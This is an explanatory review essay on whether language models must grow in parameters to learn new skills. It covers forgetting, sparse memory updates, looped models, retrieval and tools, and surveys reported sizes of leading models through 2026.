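In one experiment, a small network is given a handwritten digit and has to indicate whether it is even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose the network is given a 4 and initially answers "4" with probability 60%, "8" with 20% and "7" with 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so the network can drop "7" and keep the others in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The divergence from its original answers is $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22. If the network instead learns from a teacher's examples that always give "8", it becomes equally accurate but has to move all its probability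 to "8", which raises the divergence to $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61.

The divergence on the new task predicted how much a network forgot, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the digits and 0.71 for the language models. (These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction, which fitted slightly better.) The size of the change in the parameters predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the correct answers closest to the original network's as written examples, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to the original network, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

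*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) similarly finds that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting, but notes that it takes a lot of computation. Even so, some change to the model is unavoidable. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, making it always right requires a divergence of at least $-\ln p$ from the original model. That is 0.7 for a skill it already shows half the time and 13.8 for one it shows once in a million attempts. If forgetting still rises with divergence at such large values, learning a truly new skill will cause more forgetting than improving a half-learned one.

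### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to confine each new fact to a small part of the network. They replaced one feed-forward layer in a model of 1.3 billion parameters with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. A token reads only the few slots that best match it. During fine-tuning, the rest of the network stays fixed, and training changes only the slots with the highest scores on this formula:

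$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \, \log\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1}$$

The first factor is slot $i$'s share of all the reads in the current batch of text. In the second, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and $|B_i|$ is the number of those batches in which the slot is used. A slot used in all 1,000 batches scores zero, however often it is read in the current batch, so training does not change it.

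The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, changing 500 memory slots, or 0.05% of the total, at each step. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of other factual questions, and scored how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse updates. The sparse updates taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

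The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of sparse updates. The memory holds about a billion numbers, so the designers had in effect added the spare capacity in advance. They also trained the memory with a simpler algorithm than the other methods. When they used that algorithm with LoRA, the score on the old test fell by only about a third, from 0.14 to 0.09, though the model learned fewer of the new facts. The test was also severe, because each batch contained 64 versions of a single fact, which tends to make a network change too much.

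In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward layers of an existing half-billion-parameter Qwen model with memory layers. They trained the new layers on general instructions until the model could write coherently again. They then used sparse updates to teach it new facts with little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning made it worse at school mathematics.

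So far, these memories have held only facts, and they may use space inefficiently. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the model needed changes to 25 slots to answer a question about a swimmer's ban. Those slots contain 25,600 parameters, about 1,000 times the 24 needed to store a 48-bit record at 2 bits per parameter. Several facts can share a slot, so the actual number of parameters per fact is lower, but nobody has filled such a memory to measure it.

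### Lack of room or lack of protection

A network may need extra parameters because it is full, or because developers have no other way to protect what it has already learned. Adila and colleagues treat these as the same problem, writing that in a network of fixed capacity, any capacity used to retain earlier learning is unavailable for new learning. That is true only when the network is full. Marek and colleagues directly tested the difference between the two reasons.

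Researchers trained two networks with 6 million parameters each, then taught both Spanish while using replay to protect what they had already learned. One had seen 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, and replay was enough for it to improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, however the researchers adjusted the penalty. It needed more capacity to learn Spanish without losing English.

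Most of the other evidence suggests that new parameters help by protecting old abilities. Rusu and colleagues found that each new column used only a fraction of its capacity, and that the fraction fell as they added columns. In the law experiment, 32 new blocks did no better than eight. Replay, reinforcement learning and sparse updates all reduced forgetting sharply in networks that didn't grow during the new training.

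Small models can nevertheless reach capacity. According to Marek and colleagues, some developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. The 6-million-parameter network reached capacity at about 17,000 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need 17 quadrillion tokens to reach that ratio. The ratio may not hold across such different sizes, and the researchers inferred that networks were at capacity from their size and loss, without measuring what they had stored. Still, a developer whose large model forgets has good reason to try replay before adding memory.

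### Loss of plasticity

A network can also stop learning while it still has spare capacity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of work that Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, reports training networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another. The networks became worse, sometimes much worse, at learning new tasks. This is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned.

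In a network that replaces negative values with zero, training can push a unit so far that its value is negative for every input and it always outputs zero. Small changes to its parameters then don't affect the error, so the training algorithm gets no signal to change them. The unit may output zero permanently, though its parameters still take up memory.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same decline in game-playing networks. Switching to units that pass on negative values separately from positive ones reduced the decline without adding a new column for each task. But there was still interference between old and new tasks.

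*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives further evidence that a shortage of room does not cause the loss of plasticity. It shows, in theory and in experiments, that deep linear networks, which omit the step that sets negative values to zero, keep their plasticity. These networks can represent far fewer functions than ordinary networks of the same size, so if a shortage of room were the cause, they should lose more plasticity. Adding parameters might well restore a network's plasticity, but that would not prove the old network had been full.

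### The big world hypothesis

All these methods assume that a model should keep what it has learned. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton questioned this in 2024 with their big world hypothesis. As quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't store everything that might matter. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that it has to take in the right information, keep it while it is useful and then discard it.

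The growth argument has the same premise, but its conclusion is that the model must get larger. On the big world view, the model should instead keep learning and discard old knowledge. The space this saves depends on how long knowledge stays useful. If a model learns a million new 48-bit facts a day, such as prices and timetables, and each is useful for 30 days, it never needs to store more than 30 million at once. At 2 bits per parameter, those facts take 720 million parameters. Keeping every fact would take 88 billion parameters after ten years, and the total would still be growing.

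Discarding works less well for knowledge that lasts. Long division will be as useful in ten years as it is now, and a model that drops it to make room for something else gains one ability by losing another. The model could relearn long division when needed, given time and examples. So the hypothesis offers a way to work within a fixed size, but it doesn't show that a fixed size is enough for every lasting skill people want from one model.

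A larger agent can keep more, but it still has to discard something. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats an agent as a program running inside a universal computer that also runs the agent's surroundings. The paper proves that such an agent is always constrained, whatever its capacity, because the world has infinitely many possible states and the agent sees only part of it.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same underlying description of reality. If such a compact description exists, an agent could learn it once and work out details from it as needed, though it would still have to look up facts that can't be derived that way, such as a stranger's date of birth.

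## Longer computation and outside storage in place of parameters

A model of fixed size can do more if it spends longer on each problem or looks things up outside its network. If either method can fully replace extra parameters, even a model that is already full doesn't have to grow to gain new skills.

### Written reasoning

A transformer with 32 layers puts each token through 32 successive steps and then has to produce the next token. That may be enough for a short calculation, but not for one with hundreds of steps that each depend on the step before. If the model writes down its intermediate results, each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the next pass through the layers can start from there. After 500 tokens of reasoning, a result may have gone through 500 × 32 = 16,000 steps, without adding any parameters to the model.

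Developers can also use more computation by having a model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer. This makes the model give its most likely answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 15%.

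Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, points out that written reasoning takes a lot of computation, needs good examples to train on and can fail because of a single wrong step. Written reasoning also passes on very little information per token. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, each token carries at most 15.6 bits, while the same position inside the network may have a vector of 2,048 numbers. The top layer's results can reach the bottom layer again only through the written token.

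### Looped models

A looped model avoids this bottleneck by sending its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If $M$ stands for the whole stack of layers and $x$ for the input vectors, an ordinary model computes $M(x)$ and a model with three loops computes $M(M(M(x)))$. The looped model takes three times as much computation but has the same parameters.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two such models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and runs each token through them four times, making 96 layer passes. The researchers had started with eight loops but cut the number to four because training was unstable. A small extra component can stop the loop early on easy tokens. On MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, the model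 scored 66% with an average of 2.5 loops and 67% with all four.

On many tests, the smaller Ouro roughly matched Qwen3-4B, which has almost three times as many parameters. It scored 82% on a set of mathematics problems where Qwen scored 60%, but 67% on MMLU, where Qwen scored 73%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the two models learned from different text, and the later stages of Ouro's training included a lot of mathematics and code. Looping saves memory rather than computation, since going through 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic per token as going through 5.6 billion once.

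Running a looped model for longer improves its results only up to the number of loops used in training. A version of the larger Ouro model trained to write out its reasoning scored 76% on olympiad problems with four loops but 39% with eight.

### Storing facts and using them

To find out what looping changes, Zhu and colleagues tested the storage and the use of facts separately, with small networks trained from scratch.

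The storage test followed Allen-Zhu and Li's method. The networks had 1 to 40 million parameters and were trained on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, 1,000 times each. Networks with four loops and ordinary networks of the same size both stored about 2 bits per parameter. The counting bound rules out a large gain from looping, because looping adds no parameters.

In the test of use, the networks solved nested arithmetic problems in which every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. For example, 5 × 7 + 4 is 39, which becomes 16. The networks had to answer immediately, without writing any steps. They needed few facts, since a multiplication table for 23 numbers has only 529 entries, but the longest problems combined up to 24 operations. The table shows the networks' accuracy on the longest problems at three levels of difficulty.

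| Network | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, used 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, used 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, used once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, used twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, used once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

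Looping improved every network. On the hardest problems, three layers used four times did far better than twelve different layers, which take the same computation but have four times as many layer parameters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a looped network has to learn a procedure only once, while an ordinary one has to learn it again at every depth where it might be needed. In another test, looped networks needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that link three facts, such as who teaches somebody's instructor's instructor.

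Zhu and colleagues also prove that a simplified kind of transformer can follow long chains of facts quickly by looping. If each loop joins pairs of known paths, the paths double in length every time, so ten loops are enough for a chain of 1,000 links. The loops replace extra layers, but the network still needs room for the facts. In the proof, its width is twice the number of items in the chart of facts, so a chart with more items needs a wider network.

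### A network with 7 million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau developed at Samsung, takes looping much further. It has about 7 million parameters in two layers. It starts with a question $x$, a first guess at the answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$. In each pass, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once. Each update uses both layers, so a round of three passes is equivalent to 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers. The model can run up to 16 rounds, or 672 layers in all.

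In ARC-AGI tests, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tiny model solved 45% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. In October 2025, these scores were higher than those of most large language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, the work won first place among the papers.

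Adding parameters didn't always help. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a two-layer version with 5 million parameters on 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 87% of 423,000 new ones. A four-layer version, with fewer repetitions to keep the total depth similar, solved 80%. The larger network may have memorised more of the 1,000 puzzles instead of learning how to solve them.

The tiny model is specialized, however, and its developers use different networks for Sudoku and ARC-AGI. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that developers train such models from scratch on the kind of task used in the competition, and that the 7 million parameters exclude the vector learned for each task. The developers also generate many altered copies of the training puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) asks whether the scores reflect general reasoning or a combination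 of assumptions suited to this dataset and extra computation on each puzzle.

Large general models have since overtaken the tiny model. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The tiny model is still good evidence that a procedure for one type of puzzle can fit into very few parameters, but it isn't evidence that a general model can be that small. A thousand such specialists would have 7 billion parameters in total, and none of them could hold a conversation.

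### Facts that no amount of thinking supplies

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, which appears neither in its parameters nor in its input. The model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the day. A thousand pages of reasoning would not improve those odds, because reasoning can only rearrange information the model already has. Taking a vote among many of the model's answers would not help either, since no date is more likely to win than any other.

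A model sometimes recalls a fact after writing about related ones, but that fact was already in its parameters. When Zhu and colleagues broke down Ouro's MMLU results by subject, they found that extra loops greatly improved scores in subjects that depend on reasoning but did little for those that depend on knowledge. If a network has no room to store a fact, it has to get that fact from an outside source.

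### Retrieval

Retrieval means looking up stored documents and placing them in the model's input. In a common design, software divides a collection of documents into passages and computes a vector for each one. It then computes a vector for each incoming question, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and adds their text to the prompt. The model still has to find the answer in that text. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this skill survived heavy pruning much better than recall did.

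DeepMind's RETRO, from 2021, was an early large-scale demonstration of using outside storage in place of parameters. It divided its input into short chunks, looked for similar chunks in a database of 2 trillion tokens and fed what it found into the network through extra attention layers. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, while using one twenty-fifth as many parameters. Some of the gain came from copying, because parts of the test text closely resembled passages in the database.

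RETRO's network still learned facts from its training text. Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Pre-Training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. During training, their models look up factual values in a database, and the training algorithm ignores errors on those values, so the network is not trained to memorise them. Zhao and colleagues report that the models are competitive with significantly larger ones on standard benchmarks.

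### A proof that lookup needs no extra parameters

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare the two ways of holding facts mathematically. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". Suppose a model holds the facts in $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each. If there are $|N|$ names and attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values, the counting bound gives

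$$P \ge \frac{|N|}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

The minimum number of parameters rises in proportion to the number of names.

Houliston and colleagues then construct a transformer that answers the same questions by querying a database. The transformer identifies which attribute the question is about, writes the beginning of a query, copies the name from the question into it, and copies the returned value into its answer. It needs at most eight layers, and its number of parameters depends only on the number of attributes, however many people or possible values the database contains.

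The growth argument does not separate the number of people from the number of kinds of question. In this construction, adding people requires no extra parameters, but adding kinds of question does, at most in proportion to the square of the number of attributes. This is only an upper limit for one hand-built design, which has a separate detector for the wording of each type of question, so it gives at most weak support to the idea that each new formulation takes up room. A network that could copy the attribute from the question, as it copies the name, might not need the extra detectors.

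Houliston and colleagues tested both methods by training very small transformers on the birthplaces, birth dates, addresses and occupations of invented people. Without a database, the smallest network that could recall 95% of the facts grew by about 8.1 parameters with each additional fact. Based on the number of possible values, each fact held 7.8 bits on average, so these networks stored about 1 bit per parameter, roughly half as much as Allen-Zhu and Li's best-trained ones.

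Networks with access to the database also needed more parameters for each added fact at first. Up to about 1,000 facts, memorising the answers was easier, so the networks did that and did badly on a new database. Beyond that, they learned to write queries, worked on databases they had never seen, and needed no more parameters as the number of facts grew.

The team also fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 invented facts. Models that memorised the facts got worse at an unrelated test of choosing the most plausible way to complete a passage. The small models' scores fell most, but even the larger models' scores fell once they had memorised more than 10,000 facts. Models that learned to use the database kept almost all their ability, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

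Real questions are much less tidy than the paper's, which all had a fixed form and an answer in the database. The database also never returned the wrong person. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. In a 2026 talk on the paper, also titled *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Odonnat listed running Python code and searching the internet among the tools still to be studied.

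### Between a parameter and a database

Engram, a design DeepSeek researchers published in 2026, is a memory inside the model that works partly like a database. It uses a fixed formula to convert the last few tokens of the text, such as the words of a famous name, into positions in a very large table. The network reads the numbers stored there and weights them according to the surrounding text.

Training sets the numbers in an Engram model's table, so they are parameters and the counting bound applies to them too. A model that has to hold more unrelated facts will eventually need a larger table. But each token uses only a few entries, so enlarging the table hardly changes the computation per token. The text alone determines which entries the network will need, so software can fetch them in advance from cheaper, slower memory. Fetching experts in advance is harder in a mixture of experts,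 because the router chooses them only when the token reaches their layer.

Engram partly supports the argument that models must keep growing. The model gets larger as it stores more facts, but the part that does the computation can stay the same size, so the amount of computation doesn't have to grow.

### Calculators, code and written skills

Outside storage can hold procedures as well as facts. A model with a calculator doesn't need to compute the 36 single-digit products involved in multiplying two six-digit numbers. It writes the multiplication in the right format, and a program returns the result. If the model can write and run code, it can use any procedure it can describe exactly, and the program will follow it without the errors that accumulate in long written reasoning.

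Developers can write procedures that are too loose for code, such as how a company wants its contracts reviewed, in plain language as skill files. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, has a short description of each file in its input and opens the full text only when a task needs it. Suppose there are 1,000 files of 2,000 tokens each, with 30-token descriptions. The descriptions take up 30,000 tokens of the input, while the full files would take up 2 million. At four bytes per token, the full files take up 8 megabytes of storage. The thousand adapters in the earlier example took up 14 gigabytes, or 1,750 times as much.

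A skill file is so small because the model already understands most of what it needs. "Check that the liability clause has a cap" is a useful instruction only to a reader who knows what a liability clause is. The file can combine and direct abilities the model already has, but it is a poor way to supply an ability that nobody can put into words, such as recognising a face. It also cannot help a model that is too weak to follow it.

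### Knowing what to look for

A database is useful only if the model retrieves the right entry. In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, the question contained the name and attribute to look up, but harder problems often don't specify this. Most of the ideas needed to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture were in published papers, but nothing in a question about points in a plane indicates that a search should include number fields of increasing degree. A person or model needs enough knowledge of both subjects to suspect a connection, and that knowledge has to be in the network, or at least in its input, before the search begins.

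The same difficulty arises with tools. A model's input has limited space for tool descriptions, so developers often add a retrieval step that first picks out a few candidates. If that step misses the right tool, the model never receives its description. *TInR* (2026) instead trains knowledge of a large set of tools into the model's parameters, so that the model can reason about them without reading their descriptions.

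A model's context window also limits how much information it can use at once. At 50 tokens per biography, a window of a million tokens holds 20,000 biographies. Biographies of everyone alive would take 400 billion tokens, so something has to select the relevant ones.

### How many items a model can keep apart

Even when everything fits into the input, a model may mix up the items. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many entity-task pairs a model can handle without mixing them up. The model received a list that assigned one task to each of several entities, followed by irrelevant text, and then had to give one entity's task. The whole list remained in the input, so a wrong answer meant the model had failed to connect the entity with its task.

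Their measure of capacity, $K_{50}$, is the number of pairs at which accuracy falls halfway from its level with a single pair to the level of chance. If a model gets 96% right with one pair and chance is 4%, $K_{50}$ is the number of pairs at which it gets 50% right. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity followed

$$K_{50} = cN^{0.82}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a constant. By this formula, keeping ten times as many items apart takes about 17 times as many parameters.

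This makes it harder to replace parameters with a longer input, because using the input well seems to require parameters too. But the evidence is thin, since the 11 models come from only four families and the largest is very small by current standards. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so the figure of 17 could be anywhere from 6 to 31.

Factors other than size also mattered. In a broader but coarser test, the Pythia models could keep only 3 to 6 items apart at every size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 went from 3 items at half a billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, then down to 16 at 7 billion. Models trained with newer methods had a median of 16 items, compared with 3 for those trained with older methods. Among the smaller models, though, Ravulapalli and Chadha could not detect an effect of training method once they allowed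 for size.

A transformer with 5 million parameters, trained on the task itself, learned to keep about four items apart. The formula, extrapolated far beyond its range, predicts less than one. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the two figures measure different things, so they don't treat the gap as a gain from training. The transformer's result does show that a small network can learn this skill. In successful runs, doubling the number of items took four to six times as many training steps.

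An agent can often avoid the limit by keeping the list in a file and looking up one entry at a time. This doesn't work when it has to compare many items with one another, unless it can write a program to do so.

### Growth outside the model

A defender of the growth argument can reply that these methods only move the growth elsewhere. This is true for facts, since a database with twice as many unrelated facts takes up about twice as much space. But the original claim was that the model itself must grow, and expanding a database costs much less than expanding a model.

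The records of everyone alive would take up 190 billion parameters in a network, or 48 gigabytes in a plain file. An ordinary network uses all its parameters for every token, at about two operations each, so a 20-token answer would take 7.6 trillion operations. A model with 8 billion parameters could instead look the record up. It might write a 30-token query, read a 10-token result and write the same 20-token answer, using about 1 trillion operations for the 60 tokens. The search itself adds almost nothing, since finding an entry in a sorted list of 8 billion takes 33 comparisons, and doubling the list adds one more.

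A mixture of experts would remove much of the difference in computation, but not in memory. A database is also easier to correct. If someone moves house, an editor changes one entry, whereas changing a fact in a network requires more training and risks making the network forget other things.

Knowledge that a model uses all the time is better stored in its parameters. Using forty extra tokens to look up a stranger's address is reasonable, but a model that had to look up the meaning of every word would spend nearly all its time on queries. A model also needs a good deal of general knowledge to write a sensible query and judge the results. It therefore makes sense to keep commonly used knowledge in the network and rare facts outside it, so that the network has to grow only if the amount of commonly used knowledge does.

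A developer pays once to train a larger model, then a little more for every token. A smaller model that reasons for longer needs less memory but may use more computation on each question. If it matches a model five times its size by generating ten times as many tokens, it uses twice as much computation per answer, and the user waits longer.

For procedures, the storage outside the model may not have to grow at all. Suppa and Kopčan, in *Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools*, studied agents that write their own small programs. Some agents kept these programs in a library for later tasks, and others threw each one away after use. In ten comparisons, covering four models and two sets of tasks in programming and airline customer service, keeping the tools made a median difference of 0.4 percentage points. The results ranged from 9.5 points worse to 6 points better, so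 a library may matter for particular tasks. Agents could generally rewrite a tool when they needed it again. Rewriting takes computation each time, however, so there is still a reason to keep a tool for a job that is run very often.

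## How large leading models have become, and what limits their size

Developers can widen a system's abilities with retrieval and longer reasoning, but they have also built much larger networks. The table lists some leading models since 2019. A published figure comes from the developer, an estimate comes from outsiders who explained their method, and a claim comes from someone who gave no method.

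| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Published |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Published |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | Claimed |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 200 billion | unknown | Estimated |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion | unknown | Estimated |
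| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Published |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | Published |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) | unknown | Estimated |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | over 1 trillion | unknown | Published |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | Published |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Published |
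| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | unknown | Estimated |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | unknown | Estimated |
| Mid-2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | unknown | Claimed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Published |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Published |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 49 billion | Published |
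| November 2026 | K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | Published |
| December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Published |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are dense networks, so their total and active counts are the same. The figures for GPT-4 come from leaks that OpenAI has never confirmed. Epoch AI, a research institute, made the two estimates for 2024. The later estimates are from Li's test of obscure facts, with his 90% ranges in brackets.

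### Growth, shrinkage and growth again

GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced only 15 months earlier. Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. If the leaks are right, GPT-4 was ten times the size of GPT-3.

Even in those years, the largest network was not the most capable. According to TMTPost's article *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, Alibaba built M6, a model with 10 trillion parameters, in November 2021, training it in ten days on 512 GPUs. M6 had more than three times as many parameters as Kimi K3, but it was extremely sparse, and the article rates it below today's small open models.

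In December 2024, Epoch AI argued that leading models had become much smaller than GPT-4. It estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, although both did better than GPT-4 on most tests. Epoch based these estimates on the speed and price of each service. A chip has to read a model's active parameters from memory to produce a token, so a fast, cheap model probably has few of them. This method can underestimate the total size of a sparse model.

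Li's scores give a rough check. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of his questions and GPT-4o 65.4%, which on his fitted line correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. This drop is far smaller than the ninefold one in the table, though either estimate could be wrong by a factor of three.

Developers had good reasons to build smaller models. Hoffmann's team had shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they trained on. The number of users rose rapidly after ChatGPT's release, which made the cost of serving a model more important. That favours a smaller model trained on more text than is optimal for training compute alone. Small models could also learn from the outputs of larger ones.

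Then total sizes rose again. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, passed a trillion parameters with Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model uses 8 of its 384 experts per token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-Max followed in September, and DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026. Chang (2026) attributes the trend in China to lower costs, eager investors and the wish to catch up with American companies, in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*.

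Mixtures of experts made this growth practical by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government project whose designers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256. This increased the total to 688 billion parameters but left the number active for each token at 33 billion. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*.

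Models have hardly grown in active parameters. Every 2026 model in the table with a published active count uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020. Parameters have also become less precise. Kimi K3 stores its weights as 4-bit numbers, so its 2.8 trillion parameters contain about 11 trillion bits. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters contain 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its counting bound is therefore only four times as high.

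### Estimates and claims for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models. Li's estimates are the most systematic substitute. They are usually uncertain by a factor of three, but the uncertainty is greater above a trillion parameters, where his line is fitted to only two open models.

The estimates also depend on how readily a model answers and whether it reasons first. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scores like an open model with 892 billion parameters and Opus 4.8 like one with 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than to a smaller network, and treats the figures for such cautious models as lower bounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose by 17.3 percentage points when it reasoned before answering, which on Li's line is equivalent to making the model 12 times larger.

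Li thinks OpenAI did enlarge the network for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72% without written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Li's explanation is plausible, but better training text could also raise the score, and the ranges for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overlap widely.

Outside estimates of a model's size can be far off even when the company has published some of the details. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, written before Moonshot released the weights, put the model's active parameter count at 50 billion. Moonshot later gave the figure as 104 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

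In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI was finishing the first stage of training a model with 2 trillion parameters, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi*. Musk said the model beat Grok 4.5 in every respect, though he has an interest in how xAI compares with its rivals. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Min Choi, a researcher whose post Musk was answering.

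TMTPost gives higher numbers for other closed models: 3 to 5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.6, nearly 8 trillion for Claude Mythos 5, and a rumoured 10 trillion for GPT-6. These figures deserve little weight. At one point the article attributes Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to OpenAI. It also puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, but Alibaba's own figure is 2.4 trillion, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026).

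### Gains at an unchanged size

Some companies have released several models with the same number of parameters, which shows what can improve without growth. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1 is the same network after further training, mostly by reinforcement learning. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition and R1 solved 79.8%. V3.2, released a year after V3 at essentially the same size, solved 73.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for V3.

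The Kimi K2 models also kept about a trillion parameters. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) dates an updated K2 to September 2025, K2.5 to January 2026 and K2.6 to April. By Moonshot's figures, the first K2 solved 65.8% of the SWE-bench tasks and K2.5 solved 76.8%. K2.5 could also interpret images, which K2 could not. For this, Moonshot trained the model further on text and images and added a component that turns images into vectors. The component has about 400 million parameters, which made the network about 0.04% larger.

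The French company Mistral improved its Large 4 model within weeks of previewing it. According to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the company reported that the model was better at coding and defensive cybersecurity, and reasoned more efficiently, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same network.

DeepSeek's training method for V4 bears most directly on the claim that each new skill needs its own parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It then trained a single model on answers which that model had generated, adjusting its token probabilities to match those of the specialists. The single model acquired the specialists' skills with fewer parameters than they had in total, so most of the specialists'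 parameters must have served the same functions.

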